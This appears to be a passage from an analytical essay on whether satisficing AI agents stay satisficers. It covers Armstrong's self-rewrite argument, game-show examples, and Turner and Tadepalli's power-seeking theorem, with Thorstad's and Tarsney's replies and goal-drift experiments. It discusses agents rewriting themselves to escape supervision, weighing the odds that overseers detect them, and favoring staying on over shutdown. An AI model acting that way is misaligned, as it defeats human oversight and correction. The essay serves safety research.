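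A maximizer can also use agents that aim at targets for parts of its work. In *Outlook*, Heitzig, Oliver and colleagues (2024) sketch systems that split a complex task into subtasks, and Dima and colleagues note that such subtasks can have targets even if the overall goal is to maximize something. For example, an agent sent to buy apples would stop once it reached its target, even if the system that sent it was still maximizing.

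## Whether a satisficer stays a satisficer

Every design so far assumes that the agent keeps the decision rule its designer gave it. An agent that can edit its own code, or write and run other programs, could replace that rule. Stuart Armstrong argued in a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, that becoming a maximizer is an easy way for a satisficer to reach its aspiration level.

Armstrong's satisficer uses the average rule. It values each paperclip at 1 and has S = 9, so it is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips. It has no reason to make more, or to keep recounting the ten as an agent with a capped utility might. But if reaching 9 takes a long and complicated plan, the agent could either work out the plan and follow it, or rewrite itself as a maximizer and let the maximizer carry out the plan. Rewriting itself this way may be a small change for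 a self-improving system. Armstrong concluded that, unless programmers can rule out every version of this trick, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

The argument that a satisficer will replace itself with a maximizer holds only if the maximizer gets at least as much expected utility as the satisficer and is easier to create than the alternatives. The satisficer must also favor the easiest of the acceptable plans.

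### Does a maximizer do at least as well?

Armstrong's reason for thinking so is short. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility U, and a satisficer sometimes makes a different one, so

E[U if the agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U if the agent satisfices U].

This is true if the two agents are otherwise identical and the rest of the world treats them alike. Armstrong mentions one exception, in which other agents punish an agent specifically for being a maximizer. This may be the normal case for an AI system under human supervision. Suppose a maximizer would make 100 paperclips if left alone, but its supervisors have a 95% chance of noticing the rewrite and shutting it down before it makes any. Rewriting then yields five paperclips on average and misses the target of nine. This protection depends on the chance of detection. If that chance falls to 90%, rewriting yields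 ten paperclips on average and meets the target.

### Is it the easy way?

How easily a satisficer can become a maximizer depends on how it works. SAT-RL already computes an optimal policy whenever it plans, so it has much of what a maximizer needs. A neural network that learned in training when to stop may not have S written anywhere in its code. It might have to retrain itself to become a maximizer, which would take a lot of work for a gain of only nine paperclips.

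A satisficer could find it easier to build a separate maximizer than to modify itself into one. One commenter on Armstrong's post thought this was the real problem, because building a helper that gathers as many resources as it can might often be simple and effective. The helper may keep gathering them after the satisficer has enough. Another commenter pointed out that a self-replicating paperclip machine would be dangerous without being anything like a maximizer. A rule against self-modification would therefore leave a large gap, and a rule against creating "a maximizer or something similar" would require someone to define "similar".

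### Permission is not a reason

Even if creating a maximizer is acceptable and easy, a satisficer may have no reason to do it. A commenter asked whether a satisficer that already expected enough would be content to remain one. The reply was that becoming a maximizer would meet the threshold, while staying a satisficer might not. That answers the question only for an agent that has trouble reaching its threshold. A radio with a threshold of S = 0.6 and a 0.65 channel already meets it, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself.

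Such a radio's behavior depends on its tie-breaking rule. Under the search rule, a designer could put ordinary plans first. If the radio picks at random, the risk that it creates a maximizer grows with each choice. If 1% of the acceptable plans involve creating a maximizer, an agent that makes 100 such choices has a 63% chance of creating at least one. The change also tends to be permanent, because a maximizer that turned itself back into a satisficer would usually lower its expected utility.

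Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even an agent with randomly selected desires is biased toward preserving them. That bias wouldn't stop Armstrong's satisficer from rewriting itself, because the rewrite keeps its utility function and changes only how it chooses.

### The game show

The argument is much stronger if the agent can't reach its target any other way. A commenter called BruceyB gave the example of Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, who goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she gets 10 if she refuses.

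Sally knows that if she wins she will take the 9, because 9 is good enough, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her target. A maximizer would refuse the 9 and take the 10, so it would expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. If Sally can only stay as she is or become a maximizer, she has to become a maximizer to meet her target.

The example is correct, but she has a reason to switch only if her target is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. If it were 8.5 or lower, she would meet it without switching. If it were above 9, she would refuse the first prize anyway and still fall short, so switching would gain her nothing.

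The example also has only two prizes to choose from after a win. Suppose she could refuse the 10 as well and get 12. A maximizer would then expect 10, but Sally could meet her target of 9 by raising her level to 10 for the rest of the show. She would refuse the 9, take the 10 and stop. So a satisficer that has to change its rule to reach its target doesn't always have to become a maximizer.

### Choosing the whole plan in advance

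Sally has trouble because she applies her target to one decision at a time. Before the coin toss, she could compare complete plans instead. The plan "take the 9 if I win" averages 8.5 and misses her target, while "refuse the 9 if I win" averages 9 and meets it. If she picks the second plan and sticks to it, she behaves exactly as a maximizer would, without rewriting anything. This case appears in the discussion as a satisficer with updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the plan that looks best from the outset, whatever it learns later.

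Sally needs to stick to her plan. Her possible plans yield between 8.5 and 9 on average, and her target is 9, the top of that range. Once she has won, both prizes are worth at least 9, so if she applied her original target again, she might take the smaller one. The planning algorithm for agents that aim at a target avoids this by updating the target. After a win, the target rises to 10, the top of the new range.

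Armstrong added the example to the post and also concluded from it that satisficers that choose whole plans would in many situations behave as maximizers anyway. Sally does because her target equals the best average any plan can achieve. With a target of 8.5, both plans would pass and her tie-breaking rule would decide between them. Another commenter made this point in defense of the satisficer.

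Armstrong also suggested that an agent with limited computing power might rewrite itself as a precaution, in case it couldn't work out every strategy in advance. If ten coin tosses came before the offers and each result mattered, a complete plan would have to cover 1,024 situations, but a single rewrite would cover them all. This seems to me the most realistic motive in the argument, although it again requires a target close to the maximum. If the target were low enough to reach with ordinary, careless choices, the agent would have no need for the precaution.

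### Thresholds that remove the incentive

In the game show, Sally has a reason to switch only because her threshold applies to an expected value. She would gain nothing by becoming a paperclip maximizer if she counted every prize above 9 as 9, because both plans would then be worth (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 to her. She would also gain nothing if she wanted the highest chance of getting at least 9, because both plans would give her a one-half chance.

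An agent with a capped utility could even lose by letting a paperclip maximizer decide for it. The maximizer would give up nine certain paperclips for a 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101, a gamble worth practically nothing to the capped agent. Armstrong acknowledged in the discussion that the dispute had become largely one about words. Satisficers tend to become maximizers under one definition and are already maximizers under the other.

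A designer could try to repair the average rule by requiring that the agent's expected utility never fall below S again. One participant objected that the agent would then blind itself or turn itself off as soon as it reached S. New observations could lower its estimate, and without them the estimate would not change.

Adding a ceiling works better than setting only a floor. A commenter proposed an agent that is satisfied only if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11. A maximizer that would make a million paperclips would exceed this range, so the agent has a reason not to create one. In 2017, Armstrong wrote about agents that lack the incentive to become maximizers, and an agent with both a floor and a ceiling can be one of them.

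The game show illustrates this if Sally wants to average between 8.25 and 8.75 paperclips. Taking the 9 after a win gives her an average of 8.5, which is within that range. If she became a maximizer, she would average 9, which is too many, so she should remain a satisficer. She still has to evaluate whole plans rather than single choices, because both prizes available after a win exceed 8.75.

However, an agent under this ceiling could still create a maximizer. The ceiling limits only the average number of paperclips, so the agent could accept a plan that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of creating a maximizer that makes a million paperclips and otherwise makes none, for an average of ten. The ceiling also limits only paperclips, so the agent could build a maximizer of something else, such as money, that makes ten paperclips on the side.

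Another commenter suggested giving the agent several targets, because a maximizer of one quantity might ruin the others. The reply was that two targets, E[U₁] > N₁ and E[U₂] > N₂, can be replaced by one, which requires the smaller of U₁ − N₁ and U₂ − N₂ to be above zero on average. But these requirements are not equivalent. Suppose both targets are 9, and a coin toss gives the agent 20 of one quantity and none of the other. The agent averages 10 of each and meets both targets, but the smaller surplus is always −9. The agent could still create a maximizer to meet several targets, but that maximizer would have to account for all of them.

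### Two outcomes against one

A satisficer might also be dangerous without changing. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in many MDPs, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. They call this seeking power, where power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to many agents that don't maximize, including satisficers.

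Their satisficer picks uniformly at random among all outcomes whose expected utility is at least S. Suppose it can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and bring about either A or B. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in any of six possible orders, and S = 3.

| Utility of shutdown | Utility of A | Utility of B | Acceptable outcomes | Chance of staying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
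| 10 | 5 | 0 | shutdown, A | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | shutdown, B | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | shutdown, A | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | shutdown, B | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | A, B | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | A, B | 1 |

Averaged over the six orders, the satisficer stays on two-thirds of the time. So does a maximizer, because it stays on in the four orders where A or B has the highest utility.

Changing S doesn't change this average, as long as at least one outcome is acceptable. With S = 7, only the best outcome is acceptable, so the satisficer acts like a maximizer. With S = 0, every outcome is acceptable, and the satisficer stays on with probability 2/3 in every order. The average stays the same because each outcome takes each utility equally often across all the orders, so the agent picks each outcome a third of the time, and two of the three require staying on. An agent that chose the worst outcome would also stay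 on two-thirds of the time.

The theorem is stated in terms of counts of orders instead of average probabilities. If the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one, then the orders that make the agent favor the larger set are at least n times as numerous as those that make it favor the smaller. In the table, n is 2. Two orders make the agent favor staying on, none make it favor shutdown, and four produce ties, which satisfies the theorem's bound. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if rearranging the utilities can redirect it from the smaller set to the larger in this way.

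The same theorem covers best-of-n sampling and quantilizers, but only if they draw from a uniform distribution. Turner repeats that condition in a post about the paper, also titled *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, and limits the claim about satisficers to "satisficers (as I formalized them)". The uniform distribution matters a lot. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a reference policy that accepts shutdown 98% of the time and brings about A and B 1% of the time each. It then shuts down with probability 100%, 90% or 80%, depending on whether shutdown ranks first, second or last. The average over these rankings is 90%, even though the larger set, A and B, has twice as many outcomes.

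### What to count

The result also depends on what the agent chooses among. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player starts on a platform with five possible actions. Suppose every action except climbing down the ladder is fatal. If utilities are assigned to first actions, most orderings of those utilities lead the agent to choose one of the four fatal actions. If they are assigned to the outcomes the agent can reach later, most orderings lead it to survive, because it has to survive to reach most of those outcomes.

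Turner and Tadepalli consider the second case more worrying and more useful in practice. In that case, even an agent that picks an outcome at random needs great skill to reach it. They compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. A satisficer that checks a few simple plans and takes the first acceptable one may never consider most of the outcomes the theorem counts.

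Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines designers replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can never leave Dreamland and does something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. In the example above, splitting shutdown into four outcomes would make the satisficer shut down two-thirds of the time.

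Either this works, and designers have an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad finds the second more plausible, but it undermines the original argument too, because the number of outcomes is no longer a guide to how an agent will value them. This is a good objection to using that number as a forecast. It doesn't refute the theorem, which covers all rearrangements of the utilities, including those that give very different values to two nearly identical kinds of sheep-counting.

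### From sets of goals to trained agents

The theorem yields a prediction only if we know how likely training is to produce each order of utilities. Suppose training makes shutdown the agent's favorite outcome 95% of the time, its second choice 4% of the time and its least favorite 1% of the time. A maximizer then stays on 5% of the time. The satisficer with S = 3 stays on 50.5% of the time, because even when it likes shutdown best, it also finds one of the other outcomes good enough.

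So if training usually gets the utilities right, this satisficer is a much worse choice than the maximizer. Raising S above 5 would fix that, but it would also turn the satisficer into a maximizer, at least in this small example.

Thorstad illustrates the general point with a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Upbringing and moral learning made the reverse preference unlikely, so the person isn't lucky to have avoided it. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more possible preference orderings that favor crime, but hardly makes crime more likely. Similarly, Thorstad argues, a capable agent with decent training data need not be lucky to prefer its own shutdown to harming people.

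Thorstad is right that the number of bad goals does not establish how likely training is to produce one, but offers only weak evidence that training will avoid them. Part of that evidence is a conversation in which GPT-4o, playing a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, declined to give every living person tumors. Knowing the right answer in that conversation is much easier than acting well through a long task with conflicting aims.

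Turner and Tadepalli accept that they haven't proved that people will build power-seeking agents. They also note that a trained agent's goals may differ from its reward. They worry that better training methods will be easier to redirect toward many different outcomes, including ones that require power. Basic deep Q-learning never leaves the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so rearranging the rewards for items can't get it to go elsewhere. An algorithm that explores the whole level can learn to go wherever the rewards are. On this account, some present systems avoid seeking power only because they aren't capable enough. The worry is plausible, but Turner and Tadepalli label much of this part of their argument as speculation.

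Christian Tarsney argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that the idea that power is useful for many goals contains an important truth but predicts little, because in many situations no option clearly gives more power than another. It predicts more for agents that have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This suggests that whether a satisficer seeks power depends on its options as well as its aspiration level, since an agent that can choose only between radio channels has no power to seek.

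### What recent systems do

The person who started the February 2026 discussion *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* argued that current language models satisfice. They finish a task and stop, and don't seem to start maximizing to reduce the remaining uncertainty about whether they succeeded. This person also argued that completing the main goal should remove the reason to pursue subgoals such as gathering resources.

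One participant replied that models stop mostly because they lose track of long contexts and learn poorly from them, and that more capable models with the same values would maximize. Another expected people to deliberately build AI systems with open-ended goals by asking them to make things as good as possible. Neither side offered an experiment. Models that stop when they finish a task are some evidence against Armstrong's conclusion, but few of their tasks have a target that they can reach only by becoming a maximizer.

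The closest experiment is probably the one by Pihlakas and Kuriakose, in which language models drifted away from the targets in their instructions. This was not Armstrong's mechanism, because the models couldn't rewrite themselves and the drift lowered their reward. An agent may therefore stop satisficing without deciding to. The models hadn't run out of context, which was far from full when the failures began. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that one cause may be training that simply adds up several rewards. If more of one reward can always make up for a shortfall in another, a model can do well by pursuing one and neglecting the rest.

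*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested whether newer models keep a goal under pressure. The models had to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Most kept to the goal when the researchers tried to make them drift. But when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its drift instead of correcting it. The assigned goal was to maximize, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a satisficer. But it suggests that a satisficer could change by taking over a task from an agent that had stopped respecting the target, a possibility Armstrong's argument leaves out.

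To test this directly, researchers could give an agent a target, an ordinary way to reach it, and tools to change its own stopping rule. They would then make the ordinary way harder and record when the agent starts to use the tools. No such test seems to have appeared by early December 2026.
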